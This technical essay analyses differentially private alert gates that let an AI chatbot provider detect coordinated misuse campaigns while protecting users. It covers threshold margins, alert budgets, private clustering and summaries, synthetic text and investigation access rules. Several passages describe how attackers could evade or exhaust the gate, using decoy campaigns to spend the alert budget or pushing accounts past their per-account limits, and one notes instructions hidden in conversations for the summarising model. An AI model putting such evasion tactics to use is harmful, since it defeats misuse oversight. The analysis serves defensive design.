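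A count of flagged conversations can reveal misuse only if the classifier is running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, while roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flagged traffic. A gate that counted recorded flags would have returned ⊥ throughout, however much misuse there was. The provider therefore needs a separate check that the classifier has processed the expected number of conversations. Strictly speaking, the number processed also depends on user data and should get some noise before anyone outside the trusted system sees it.

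### One person with many accounts

Each account adds at most one to the count, but the people who need protection may have several accounts. Someone who asks about the same topic from five accounts raises the count by five, which makes the gate more likely to trigger. It also weakens their privacy guarantee, because the ε that applies to them is five times the per-account ε.

These people may care more about privacy than most. Amin and colleagues give the example of someone who opens a new private browser session before each visit to an embarrassing website. A system that applies its privacy guarantee to each browser cookie would treat every visit as a different person, so this careful user would get less protection than others. A chatbot that people can use without logging in would have the same problem.

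To avoid it, the provider has to know which accounts belong together, so it needs to keep more personal information. Even counting by account requires an identifier on every conversation for as long as the gate uses that conversation. Amin and colleagues see a conflict here between differential privacy and data minimisation, the principle that a company should hold as little personal data as it can.

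The provider could merge accounts that share a verified phone number or payment card and count each merged group once. Someone whose work and private accounts are linked this way would then get the privacy protection of a single unit. Campaign operators usually try to avoid such links, so their forty accounts would still count as forty. People who hide the links for innocent reasons would also count several times and have weaker protection.

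Anyone with enough accounts can also cause alerts deliberately. If the alert limit is ten, someone could use up the budget with ten harmless campaigns and then start the real one. Large numbers of accounts may not be hard to obtain. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Far fewer people could be behind these accounts.

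A company that builds an app on the provider's model may send thousands of customers' conversations through one account. Together, those conversations add at most 1 to any count, so the gate would not detect a campaign run through the app. If the company passes on an identifier for each customer, the provider can count customers instead of accounts. The customer then becomes the protected unit, and the company's account as a whole gets much weaker protection.

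## Setting the threshold and spending the budget over a year

Once a provider has fixed its categories and classifiers, it must choose a threshold for each category, an alert limit and a total ε. Suppose it tests 1,000 categories every day for a year, or 365,000 queries. Each query counts the accounts that matched one category on one day. The provider promises ε = 1 per account for the year and accepts a 5% chance that noise causes at least one wrong answer in that time.

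Every category has an ordinary count, which comes from innocent interest and classifier errors. A threshold close to this count will produce false alerts, and one far above it will miss campaigns. Dwork and Roth give a bound for AboveThreshold that helps to find the right distance. With probability at least 1 − β, the algorithm answers ⊥ to every count below T − α and ⊤ to every count above T + α, where

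α = 8(ln k + ln(2/β))/ε

and k is the number of queries. (The bound assumes that no count before the last one reaches T − α.) With k = 365,000, β = 0.05 and ε = 1, the margin α is about 132 accounts. A count within 132 of the threshold could get either answer.

The number of queries has little effect on the margin because the bound grows only with the logarithm of that number. Testing 2,000 categories instead of 1,000 would widen the margin by less than six accounts.

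### The cost of ten alerts

A margin of 132 accounts allows one alert a year. The simplest way to allow ten is to run AboveThreshold ten times, each time with ε/10. All ten runs must finish without an error, so each may have only a tenth of the failure probability, as in the proof in *Differentially Private All-Pairs Min Cut Values*. The margin becomes 80 × (ln 365,000 + ln 400), or about 1,504 accounts.

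The textbook formula overstates the margin that a given amount of noise requires. It leaves as much room for the threshold noise as for the query noise, although AboveThreshold draws the threshold noise only once and is unlikely to draw an extreme value. Laplace noise of scale b lies farther than b·ln(1/p) from zero with probability p. If half of the 5% covers the threshold noise and the other half covers all the query noise, then

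margin = (threshold scale) × ln(2/β) + (query scale) × ln(2k/β).

In this configuration, the margin is 3.7 times the threshold noise scale plus 16.5 times the query noise scale. This lowers the margin needed for one alert from 132 to 73, and for ten runs from 1,504 to about 780, without changing the algorithm.

The version by Lyu and colleagues reduces the noise itself, in three steps.

| Design for ten alerts at ε = 1 | Threshold noise scale | Query noise scale | Margin |
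|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of AboveThreshold | 20 | 40 | 780 |
| One noisy threshold for all ten alerts | 2 | 40 | 667 |
| Half the query noise, for plain counts | 2 | 20 | 337 |
| Budget split 1 : c^(2/3) | 5.6 | 12.2 | 221 |

The second row keeps one noisy threshold for the whole year. The third uses the smaller query noise that is sufficient for plain counts.

The last row changes how the gate divides its budget between ε₁ for the threshold and ε₂ for the alerts. An equal split puts noise of scale 2 on the threshold and scale 20 on the queries, so nearly all the error comes from the queries. Lyu and colleagues choose the split that minimises the variance of the comparison between the two, which for plain counts is

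2(Δ/ε₁)² + 2(cΔ/ε₂)².

With ε₁ + ε₂ fixed, the variance is smallest when ε₁ : ε₂ = 1 : c^(2/3). For ten alerts this ratio is 1 : 4.64, so the threshold gets ε₁ = 0.177 and the alerts get ε₂ = 0.823. A provider could minimise the margin instead of the variance, but this would reduce the margin by only about three more accounts.

### How large a campaign must be

For both answers to be reliable, the threshold must be 221 above the ordinary count, and a campaign must raise the count to 221 above the threshold, which means adding about 440 accounts. If 500 accounts match a category on a normal day, the threshold should be about 721, and the gate will reliably respond, apart from the 5% exception, only when about 942 accounts match. Those 440 added accounts are far more than the ten that every private mechanism needs at ε = 1, and a campaign of forty would go unnoticed.

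A provider can use smaller margins if it does not need every answer to be right. The noise must stay small in all 365,000 queries to avoid false alerts, but in only one to catch a particular campaign. *Function Privatization in the Local Model* (2026) therefore proves a bound with a different margin on each side of the threshold. *Time-Aware Projections* (2024), which uses the sparse vector technique to keep checking a changing network, also treats the two sides separately. For one alert in this configuration, ordinary counts must stay about 61 below the threshold, but a campaign needs to reach only 22 above it. For ten alerts, the margins are 221 below and 66 above, or 287 accounts in total.

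Even this calculation is cautious, because it combines extreme threshold noise with extreme query noise, and the two rarely occur together. If we instead use the distribution of the difference between them, a threshold 187 accounts above the ordinary count keeps the chance of any false alert in the year below 5%. A campaign that reaches 31 accounts above this threshold has a 95% chance of causing an alert on its first day. That is 218 accounts above the ordinary count, about half the original 440.

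A campaign that continues for several days is easier to catch because the gate draws new query noise each day. After five days at the same size, a campaign only a few accounts above the threshold has a 95% chance of having triggered an alert. But the threshold noise stays the same all year, so an unlucky draw can make the gate slightly too strict or too lenient throughout.

The choice of c affects these numbers much more than the number of questions does:

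| Alert limit | Margin on each side | Campaign size for reliable answers throughout | Campaign size for a 95% chance on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 81 | 41 |
| 5 | 125 | 250 | 122 |
| 10 | 221 | 443 | 218 |
| 50 | 939 | 1,879 | 943 |

Unless otherwise stated, the figures assume ε = 1 and the split by Lyu and colleagues. With an alert limit of one, the gate could just about catch the forty-account campaign, but that alert would leave the provider without a gate for the rest of the year. With a limit of ten, catching the campaign would take an ε of about 5.5, because the noise is inversely proportional to ε. Testing weekly instead of daily would reduce the ten-alert margin by only 24 accounts, but campaigns could run for up to a week before the first test.

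These sizes also assume that the ordinary count never varies. If it averages 1,000 and fluctuates independently from day to day with a standard deviation of 32, then with 365,000 such counts a year, a rise of about 165 will occur by chance about once in twenty years. A busy category may therefore need almost as much room for natural variation as for privacy noise.

### Finding the ordinary count

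The threshold is public, and the privacy proof assumes that it does not depend on private data, so the provider can't set it by adding 187 to last month's raw count. Publishing 1,000 noisy baselines wouldn't work either, because they would be as inaccurate as any other 1,000 counts released under one privacy budget.

One solution is to test how much each count has risen since the previous week. The ordinary rise is close to zero, so the provider does not need to know the baseline. But a test of rises needs the full query noise. The best split for ten alerts becomes 1 : (2c)^(2/3), and the margin increases from 221 to about 406. A campaign would need about 810 accounts for reliable answers throughout, and a campaign that grew by a hundred accounts a week might never cause an alert.

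The provider could also guess the baseline from public information or other services' experience. A guess that is 300 too high hides campaigns of several hundred accounts, while one that is 300 too low causes an alert almost immediately. That alert is a differentially private output, so the provider may raise the threshold in response. But each such alert uses up one of its ten alerts, and with 1,000 categories the provider could easily use all of them in the first week. Starting with thresholds that are too high is probably safer.

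### Exponential noise

Laplace noise is equally likely to raise or lower a count. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleash the Power of Ellipsis*, replace the query noise with exponential noise, which is never negative and has half the variance at the same scale. Exponential noise is sufficient here because the gate publishes only whether a count passed the threshold, while the Laplace mechanism publishes the noisy count itself. The noise pushes every count upwards, so the threshold needs a correction, which they calculate by maximising the probability that the gate answers a run of queries correctly.

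Their accuracy bound for one alert is 4(ln k + ln(2/β))/ε, half the textbook figure. In this configuration it gives 66 instead of 132. Most of that improvement is due to the looseness of the textbook bound, since the more careful calculation for Laplace noise already gave 73. In experiments on six datasets, Liu and colleagues report improvements of 2% to 50% in how well the technique finds the highest-scoring items.

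Exponential noise can be used for the threshold, as Durfee (2023) proved in *Unbounded Differentially Private Quantile and Maximum Estimation*. Liu and colleagues later said that it cannot. Their condition requires the noise to hide a shift of the threshold in either direction, but the privacy proof only requires raising the threshold, and exponential noise can hide an upward shift.

With exponential noise on both sides of the comparison and ten alerts, the campaign size needed for a 95% chance of detection on the first day falls from 218 to about 198. The gain is small because most of the margin protects against false alerts, which come from rare large positive noise, and exponential noise produces such values about as often as Laplace noise of the same scale. Exponential noise is still worth using because it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

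### When the questions are known in advance

A provider that can wait until it has all the counts could use the exponential mechanism instead of a gate. This mechanism, which is different from adding exponential noise, picks one option from a list at random, and options with high scores are much more likely to be picked. For plain counts, the probability of picking a category is proportional to e^(ε × count), so one more account multiplies a category's weight by at most e^ε. To pick ten categories, the provider runs the mechanism ten times, with ε/10 each time, and removes each winner from the list.

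Lyu and colleagues derive a margin for a single pick of

(ln(k − 1) + ln((1 − β)/β))/ε,

which is about 16 accounts for 365,000 options. This is less than an eighth of the textbook figure for AboveThreshold. The comparison flatters the exponential mechanism, since the textbook figure is so loose. For ten campaigns, all of which the provider wants to find with 95% probability, the exponential mechanism needs each to lead the ordinary counts by about 181 accounts. The gate needs about 245 by the direct calculation. So the advantage is real but much smaller than eightfold. Lyu and colleagues also found the exponential mechanism more accurate in experiments on item frequencies from real datasets.

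Waiting a year to find a campaign is rarely acceptable, so a provider would have to run the exponential mechanism more often and divide the budget among the picks. If it picks one category from 1,000 each quarter, the top category needs a lead of about 45 accounts. If it picks every day for a year, the lead must be about 5,800. The gate uses no additional budget on days when it raises no flag, but the exponential mechanism uses budget every time it runs.

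The exponential mechanism also always selects a category, so in a quarter without any campaigns it would flag an innocent one. The provider could add a "nothing to report" option with a fixed score, as *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* does in one of its selection steps. Each category's score should also be the amount by which its count exceeds its threshold, or the mechanism would keep selecting the most popular subject.

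The exponential mechanism is the better choice for reviewing data at fixed intervals when the data is already complete. A gate suits a provider that wants to react within a day, or whose analysts think of new questions during the year. A provider could run both, but their ε values would add up.

If it prefers to keep the gate for a fixed list, it can instead improve the gate as Lyu and colleagues suggest, by setting a higher threshold and going through the unselected queries again until the gate has selected c queries. Liu and colleagues similarly put every query that got ⊥ back into the queue. Repeating queries uses no extra privacy budget as long as the alert limit stays the same. But it gives ordinary counts more chances to cause a false alert, so running each daily query five times would add about 20 accounts to the margin. Daily queries already test campaigns that last several days more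 than once, without this increase.

### When the alerts run out

If the tenth alert comes in March, even a campaign of ten thousand accounts in April produces no alert.

Liu and colleagues point out that false alerts count toward the limit and so prevent later true positives from appearing. If the provider sets every threshold only 100 above the ordinary count, it can expect about 60 false alerts a year, and its ten alerts would last about two months. If it sets them 150 above, it can expect about one false alert a year. Losing one of its ten alerts this way may be worthwhile, because the provider could then catch a campaign on the first day with about 181 accounts instead of 218.

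A single real campaign can also use up all the alerts if it stays above the threshold for ten days. After an alert, the provider should therefore stop testing that category, or raise its threshold, until it has dealt with the campaign. This rule depends only on the gate's earlier answers, so the privacy proof still holds.

An attacker could probably use up the gate's limit for the whole year with about 220 accounts that each asked about the same ten subjects on one day, because the same accounts can be reused for every decoy.

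*Big Bird* (2025) studies a similar attack on systems that measure web advertising, where one party can pose as many websites and drain a shared privacy budget. It finds no earlier work on denial-of-service attacks against privacy budgets. Limits on the number of requests do little to help, because the budget each request uses depends on how much data it draws on. *Big Bird* uses quotas instead. A misuse gate could allow at most three alerts a month, or three from any group of related categories, and then suspend the affected tests. An attacker could still disable the gate for a month or for one group of categories, but could not disable the whole gate for the rest of the year.

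A provider might respond by choosing a very high alert limit. At a fixed ε, this reduces accuracy, as the table above shows. Keeping the noise low instead weakens privacy. In a setting with very many positive answers, *Differentially private testing for relevant dependencies in high dimensions* obtains an ε of up to about 450 for a version of the sparse vector technique and regards this value as practically no privacy at all.

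### Starting a new run

A provider that has used its ten alerts can start a new run with another ε of 1. For an account with data in both runs, the total is ε = 2. If the provider starts a new run every January, an account with data in five of the runs reaches ε = 5, while an account with data in only one has ε = 1.

Advanced composition usually reduces the total ε when there are many runs with a small ε each, but it does not help with so few. For five runs at ε = 1 and a δ of one in a trillion, the formula that Lyu and colleagues quote gives a total of about 25, compared with 5 from simple addition. Durfee shows that, for plain counts, a single run of AboveThreshold composes as though its threshold noise used only half of ε₁. If a provider wants a total ε of 1 from separate one-alert runs, this makes advanced composition worthwhile from about 32 runs instead of 56.

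To promise a total ε of 1 over ten years, the provider would need to run each year's gate with ε = 0.1. All the margins would be ten times as large, and even a campaign of 2,000 accounts might not trigger an alert on its first day.

The provider often does not need to renew the budget, because the privacy guarantee limits the number of alerts, not the number of days. If the gate has given three alerts by the end of December, it can keep the same noisy threshold in January with seven alerts left, and the total ε for both years remains 1. Doubling the number of queries over the second year adds only about eight accounts to the margin. Renewing on a fixed date would discard the seven unused alerts and add to every continuing user's privacy loss. I would renew only when the alerts have run out, and I would tell users first.

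Privacy losses also add up across gates that run side by side. If the fraud team and the weapons team each have a gate with ε = 1, an account that appears in both has a combined ε of 2, even if the teams never share their results. *BR-MoE* (2026), a design for private traffic analytics, makes this point about several recipients of one data stream and uses a single ledger for all of them. The ledger deducts each release's privacy loss from the remaining budget before delivery and blocks any release that would exceed that budget. The deduction stands even if a later step fails. Likewise, if a misuse gate crashes and loses its noisy threshold, drawing a new one starts a new run, and the ledger must deduct the privacy loss of that run too.

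### Charging accounts separately

In the scheme described so far, every alert counts against a limit shared by all users, even though most accounts did not contribute to that alert. Per-user accounting instead removes each account once it has contributed to k alerts, so the gate never has to stop.

Kaplan and colleagues illustrate the benefit of their algorithm, ThresholdMonitor, with a stream in which every user takes part in exactly three large groups, while the number of groups grows with the population. The ordinary sparse vector technique has to spend privacy budget on every group and loses the smaller ones in the noise. ThresholdMonitor needs budget for only three, because no one contributes to more.

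The proof is difficult because a count just below the threshold also reveals something about the accounts in it, but produces no alert and so doesn't bring them closer to removal. Kaplan and colleagues show that this can't happen often. A count close to the threshold has a good chance of causing an alert, so after enough near misses an account will probably have reached its limit. For the proof, they add two separate noises to each count and cap one. The constants in their proof are too large for a misuse gate. With nine contributions per account, ε = 1 and a total δ of one in a trillion, one of the noises has a scale of more than 100,000 accounts.

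Cohen and Lyu (2023), in *The Target-Charging Technique for Privacy Analysis across Interactive Computations*, found a simpler method with far less noise. (This is Xin Lyu, not the Min Lyu of the version above.) It runs as follows:

1. Give every account a counter that starts at zero.
2. For each query, add Laplace noise to the count and compare the result with the plain threshold, which has no noise of its own.
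3. If the result is below the threshold, output ⊥ and leave the counters unchanged.
4. Otherwise raise an alert and add one to the counter of every account that the query counted.
5. Remove any account whose counter has reached k.

This protects account A because each test involving A can be treated as having two stages. In the first, a biased coin flip determines whether A's data can affect the answer. If it can't, the answer is ⊥ and reveals nothing about A. If it can, the second stage produces an answer that reveals a little about A and has a chance of nearly one half of being an alert. On average, A's data can therefore affect only about two answers for each alert that A contributes to. The counter records these alerts, and a small δ covers the unlikely case in which A's data affects far more than two answers per alert.

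Covering that unlikely case requires a lot of noise. With k = 9, ε = 1 and a δ of one in a trillion, the constants in their theorem give a noise scale of 109. A campaign would then need about 1,900 accounts to have a 95% chance of triggering an alert on the first day. Cohen and Lyu mention that exact probabilities would tighten the bound. In this configuration, using them reduces the noise scale to about 75 and the campaign size to about 1,300 accounts, compared with 218 for the ordinary gate with ten alerts. Per-user accounting is more accurate than the ordinary gate only if the provider wants more than about 70 alerts a year, or 100 with the published constants.

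*Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* uses the same kind of gate and finds that this overhead is not the bottleneck in its algorithm, but the overhead is the bottleneck for a provider that expects ten alerts a year. A very large service with thousands of categories and many small, unrelated abuse networks might well need hundreds of alerts a year, and for that, Cohen and Lyu's method is much better than an ordinary gate with a very high alert limit.

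It also makes deliberate exhaustion harder. An attacker who triggers nine alerts with 1,300 accounts uses up only those accounts' limits, and the gate keeps working for everyone else.

But the algorithm leaves those 1,300 accounts out of every later count. If they start a real campaign the next day, the gate cannot detect it, however active they are. An attacker who knows the value of k could make accounts invisible to the gate by first having them take part in nine harmless decoys. Even without such planning, the provider would have to act on one of a persistent ring's first nine alerts, because a lack of further alerts could mean either that the ring has stopped or that the algorithm has removed it.

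Innocent accounts also reach the limit. If 1,000 ordinary users match a category on the day of an alert, the alert counts toward the limit for all of them, as it does for the campaign's accounts. People with a lasting interest in a sensitive subject will tend to drop out of the count first, so the number of ordinary users counted falls during the year. A threshold that was right in January may be several hundred accounts too high by autumn, and the provider can't look at the raw count to correct it.

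The provider can restore removed accounts and reset their counters, but this gives them a new allowance of nine alerts and adds 1 to their total ε. The provider would have to reset every account at once or choose which to restore by a rule that doesn't depend on the counters. Otherwise, a public list of restored accounts would reveal who had contributed to nine alerts.

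## What may be shown after an alert

An alert consists of the name of a query and the fact that its noisy count passed the noisy threshold. Suppose the gate from the last section, with ε = 1 for the year and a limit of ten alerts, raises an alert for the category "requests for search-engine keywords about online casinos". About 500 accounts match this category on an ordinary day, the threshold is 687, and a campaign has brought the total to 718. The analyst learns only that the category passed, not how many accounts matched, what the conversations have in common, or who wrote them.

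Comparing the alert with earlier alerts, or with public reports about casino spam, is post-processing and adds nothing to ε. Anything else requires going back to the raw data, which adds to ε. A noisy count adds the least, and a description of the pattern usually adds more. Real conversations and account names can't be released under any reasonable ε.

### Counts and breakdowns

The provider can't release the noisy count that the gate has just tested, so any count it releases needs fresh noise. Lyu and colleagues set aside a third share of the privacy budget, ε₃, for this noise. With up to c alerts, the noise has scale cΔ/ε₃, and the total budget becomes ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃. If ε₃ is 0.2 and c is ten, the scale is 50, so about one released count in twenty will be wrong by more than 150. If the provider also keeps the total at 1, the gate has only 0.8 left, and the smallest campaign it can catch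 on the first day with 95% probability grows from 218 accounts to about 272.

The provider could instead release counts for only two alerts a year, with ε = 0.1 for each. The noise then has scale 10, and 95% of counts are within 30 of the true value. Analysts may choose the two after seeing the alerts, as long as they base the choice only on differentially private outputs.

A fresh count is particularly useful for identifying false alerts. If noise triggered the alert on an ordinary day, the new count would be near 500, far below the threshold of 687, and the analyst could close the case without reading anyone's messages.

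Some breakdowns use no more privacy budget than a total. If the provider assigns each account to one home country, removing an account changes only one country's count, so a full table by country has the same ε as a single count. At ε = 0.1, if 200 countries each had a true count of zero, noise would probably make one of them show about 50 accounts, but a campaign with 200 accounts in one country would still stand out.

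### Descriptions written from keywords

A count does not explain what the matching conversations are about. *URANIA*, the Google system mentioned earlier for its private clustering, produces short descriptions of groups of conversations under differential privacy. Liu and colleagues designed it as follows:

1. As in Clio, one model summarises each conversation and another turns the summary into an embedding.
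2. A differentially private version of k-means computes cluster centres, using a budget of ε_c. The system assigns each conversation to its nearest centre but never releases the assignments.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster, using ε_size, and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small.
4. A language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each of a sample of conversations in the cluster. The system counts how often each keyword occurs, adds noise to every count, using ε_hist, and keeps the most frequent keywords.
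5. A language model writes a title and a description from those keywords alone.

The last step is post-processing, because the model that writes the description never sees a conversation. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, point out that the guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a model's skill at removing private details. It also holds if a user hides instructions to the model in a conversation. The total ε is ε_c + ε_size + ε_hist, plus any ε used for the keyword list. Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, so releasing keyword counts for thousands of clusters uses no more ε than releasing them for one.

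Liu and colleagues compared *URANIA* with a simplified, non-private imitation of Clio on a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations. Their settings had a total ε between 5 and 17 per conversation, if we include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list. At an ε of 17, the private summaries covered 72% of the topics in the non-private ones. Coverage fell to 46% at 14, 27% at 8 and 8% at 5, while the same system without noise reached 91%. The number of clusters dropped from about 3,700 to 300.

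Language models that compared the two kinds of summary chose the private one 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because a model that scored the summaries separately on a scale from 1 to 5 gave both kinds an average below 1.4. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The non-private system filed this under Russian language support, while *URANIA* filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", a title that would not help an investigator.

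Liu and colleagues also tested privacy directly. They made up 100 conversations, one of them about a sensitive medical matter, and ran both systems 200 times, leaving out the sensitive conversation in half the runs. They then used a simple detector to predict from the summaries whether it had been included. The detector hardly worked against either system. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.53 against *URANIA* at ε = 21 and 0.58 against the imitation of Clio. Knop and Liu call *URANIA*'s protection significantly stronger, but with 200 runs each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be chance.

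A stronger attack shows a much larger difference between Clio and *URANIA*. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried to extract a user's illness from the published descriptions, using artificial medical conversations and a local copy of Clio. Every illness that the attack named from Clio's descriptions was correct. Against *URANIA*, the attack was right 15% to 51% of the time at ε = 25 and 58% to 100% of the time at ε = 50, depending on the language models used. Noise therefore gives real protection even at ε = 25, where the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, but the protection weakens as ε grows.

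### Whether rare topics survive

If a model proposes keywords freely, the keyword list can leak data in the same way as a list of categories drawn from users' conversations. Liu and colleagues therefore use partition selection in three of their four ways of building the list. This method counts how many conversations contain each proposed keyword, adds noise to the count, and keeps the keyword only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold.

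*URANIA*'s formula for this threshold depends on ε, δ and the number of keywords each protected unit may contribute. It gives the following values.

| Protected unit | Keywords per unit | ε | δ | Noisy count must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 5 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 55 |
| Account | 5 | 1 | 1 in a trillion | 135 |
| Account | 1 | 1 | 1 in a trillion | 27 |
| Account | 1 | 0.1 | 1 in a trillion | 247 |

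With the settings in the first row, a keyword found in forty conversations would appear on the list only about 2% of the time. A keyword found in only one account's conversations appears with probability at most δ, however alarming it is. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) studies methods in which an item's chance of release depends only on how often it occurs, so the name of a nerve agent is no more likely to be released than an equally common harmless word.

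A misuse topic therefore survives only if many accounts share it. In *URANIA*, rare topics can also disappear at other steps. A language model cuts the several thousand surviving keywords to about 200, with instructions to favour common ones where necessary, and the noisy cluster centres may miss small groups. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering drops certain types of conversation as ε falls, but they could not tell which, and they did not test misuse topics.

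After an alert, the provider can skip the clustering, because the gate's category has already picked out the relevant conversations. It could collect one keyword from each matching account. At ε = 1, a keyword shared by the 218 casino accounts would easily pass partition selection, but ten such descriptions a year would add 10 to the total ε. At ε = 0.1 for each description, a keyword that appeared only in those 218 accounts would have about a 3% chance of passing.

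A fixed public list of 200 keywords works better here because it needs no partition selection. At ε = 0.1, the noise on each count has scale 10 and is unlikely to exceed 100 for any keyword, so a keyword from 218 accounts would be obvious. But someone must have thought of the keyword in advance, and the 500 ordinary accounts contribute keywords too. If all ten alerts come with a noisy count and keywords, each released at ε = 0.1, the total ε for the year rises from 1 to 3.

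Google has used *URANIA* on real conversations, for a purpose that suits it much better. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses …*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) sorted 2.1 million Gemini conversations into about 800 clusters and discarded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. One cluster, for example, was about turning photographs into oil paintings. They report a total ε of at most 0.04 for their statistics, with one conversation as the protected unit.

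Such a small ε is possible partly because they drew a random sample, and a conversation outside the sample can't affect the result. For example, an algorithm with ε = 1 has an ε of about 0.017 for the whole population if it runs on a random 1% of it. A provider looking for campaigns can't rely on sampling this way, because a 1% sample would contain about two of the 218 casino accounts.

An analyst with an alert usually has specific questions, such as which languages the accounts use or what they do with the keywords. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for answering such questions. The system identifies which attributes the questions concern, sorts every conversation by them, and releases a synthetic table with approximately the same statistics as the real one. Where partition selection has removed rare categories, the system uses a language model to suggest other categories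 from general knowledge.

With ε between 1 and 10, answers to factual questions about two sets of conversations were right 53% to 72% of the time when based on *SHIP*'s table, and 3% to 23% of the time when based on *URANIA*'s summaries. The comparison favours *SHIP*, which Chen and colleagues designed for this task, but the task is close to what an analyst needs to do after an alert. *SHIP* did badly at recovering long sequences of topics within a conversation, even at ε = 10, so an operator who worked through the same ten steps in every conversation could be hard to recognise in the table.

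### Artificial examples

Reviewers would rather read a few conversations than a list of keywords. Private synthetic text might allow this. A model writes new conversations that resemble the real ones, with a guarantee that limits how much each real conversation can influence the output.

*Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) uses the sparse vector technique to do this. The method gives a language model about 250 real, private texts in parallel and asks for something similar to each. It then writes one new text, a word or part of a word at a time, by averaging the model's predictions for what comes next. At each step, the model also makes a public prediction, without seeing any private text, and the method tests whether this differs from the private average by more than a noisy threshold. If it doesn't, the method uses the public prediction,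 and the privacy loss does not grow with the number of such steps. Otherwise, it picks the next word from the private average, which uses some of the privacy budget.

This saves the most in text with a rigid format, where as little as 20% of the output had to come from the private predictions. When the method generated film records at ε = 1, the technique raised the share of records with valid formatting from 81% to as much as 96%, and the number of records from about 94 to 893.

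The batch size is a problem for misuse work. If each of the 718 accounts that match the casino query supplied one conversation, they would fill fewer than three batches, and most of the texts in each batch would come from ordinary users. The output might describe a typical request for casino keywords, but it would probably not show the unusual phrasing that links the campaign's accounts.

Recent tests suggest that private synthetic text often loses specific facts, even when hundreds of the original texts contain them. In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) collected articles about fictional creatures and articles from recent news. They generated synthetic versions, trained a language model on them and asked it questions whose answers appeared in about 200 or more of the original texts. Synthetic text made without differential privacy passed on much of this knowledge,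 but the leading private methods generally failed to, even at ε = 100. A human reader might notice a detail that a model fails to learn, so the test may understate what an investigator could learn from a handful of examples. Still, investigators need such details, for instance the web address that 200 accounts are promoting.

Newer methods may do better. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) reports that, at ε = 1, its text is closer to the private originals than that of competing methods. But its δ of one in a million is far too large for a service with a billion accounts, and text that resembles the originals on average may not preserve their facts.

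For now, synthetic examples and keywords are probably more useful for dismissing alerts than for proving misuse. If a query for stalking passes its threshold but the synthetic examples all look like job applications, the analyst can attribute the alert to a classifier error without reading the real conversations. To confirm a misuse campaign, the analyst still has to read some of them.

### Opening real conversations

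Suppose the provider lists the matching accounts after every alert. If account A matches the casino query, A is on the list whenever the gate raises the alert, which happens with a probability of about 95%. Without A's data, A can't be on the list. The bound for flags on one account then requires

0.95 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ,

so δ must be at least 0.95, whatever the value of ε. A gate with ε = 0.01 would make no difference. Liu and colleagues recognise the same problem in *URANIA*. To measure quality, they need to know which description belongs to which conversation, and they note that this mapping violates differential privacy and never release it.

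Reading a small sample doesn't solve the problem. If reviewers open 20 of the 718 accounts at random, A's chance of being among them is about 2.6%, which is still 26 billion times a δ of one in a trillion. Removing the names doesn't help either, because the text itself is A's data.

The whole procedure, from the gate to the reviewer's screen, therefore has no meaningful differential privacy guarantee, but the risk varies greatly between accounts. For each account, the gate's ε still limits what the results reveal, except for an added δ equal to the chance that someone opens the account. An account that matches no category is never opened. If the chance of any false alert in the year is 5% and the provider has 1,000 categories, an innocent account in a typical quiet category has roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of being listed because of noise. Most people would accept that risk, but the formal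 definition has to cover the worst case, an innocent account that matches the same query as a large campaign.

### An alert as grounds for an investigation

The provider could treat an alert as permission to start an investigation, and from then on protect users with access rules instead of ε. If each of the 1,000 categories has 500 ordinary matches a day, the classifiers produce half a million daily, far more than anyone could justify reading. Ten alerts a year like the one about casinos would lead to about 7,000 matches.

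An alert is like the grounds for a search warrant, except that it can't provide the reason to suspect a particular person that a warrant normally requires. At ε = 1, a vague suspicion about account A stays vague after an alert. A's own match with the category is stronger evidence, but about 70% of the accounts that match the casino query are innocent. Whoever approves the investigation should therefore allow investigators to examine the pattern in stages, but not to open 718 full histories.

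The analyst could first request a fresh count and keywords. If these still suggest a campaign, someone outside the misuse team could approve reading 20 matching conversations with names removed. About six of them would come from the campaign, and the chance of finding none is less than 1 in 1,000. If the six share a web address, the provider can automatically search the other matching conversations for it and reveal only the accounts that used it. For most of the 500 ordinary users, no person would then read their messages. Reviewers should see only the matching conversations at first, and their access should expire when the case closes.

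These rules need a log, which investigators can't edit, of who opened which conversation, when, and under which alert. An auditor could then check for searches made without an alert and investigations that went beyond what was approved. Publishing totals from the log would help users judge the system, but those totals need noise too. If the provider announced that it had opened exactly 718 accounts after the alert, it would reveal the number the gate was supposed to hide.

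Providers also have classifiers that flag individuals, and Anthropic's safety staff can trace Clio's results back to accounts. If reviewers can use these systems to open the same conversations without an alert from the gate, requiring an alert does little to restrict their access.

Privacy advocates could fairly object that ε then describes the least intrusive step of the process. A user who reads that misuse monitoring has ε = 1 per year will probably assume it covers everything the provider does, including having an employee read their messages. The provider would have to state separately that ε limits what the alerts reveal and that only the access rules protect a conversation once an investigation starts.

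The objection also raises the question of whether the gate needs noise. A threshold without noise would keep just as many conversations closed and could catch smaller campaigns. Noise is useful when alerts reach people who don't see the conversations, such as a wider group of analysts, other AI companies or outside researchers. It also helps if outsiders can infer an alert from what the provider does next, for example by running 39 accounts and watching whether an investigation follows. If only investigators who may open the conversations anyway learn of an alert, the noise makes campaigns harder to find and gives users almost no benefit.

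## Giving suspects less protection than other users

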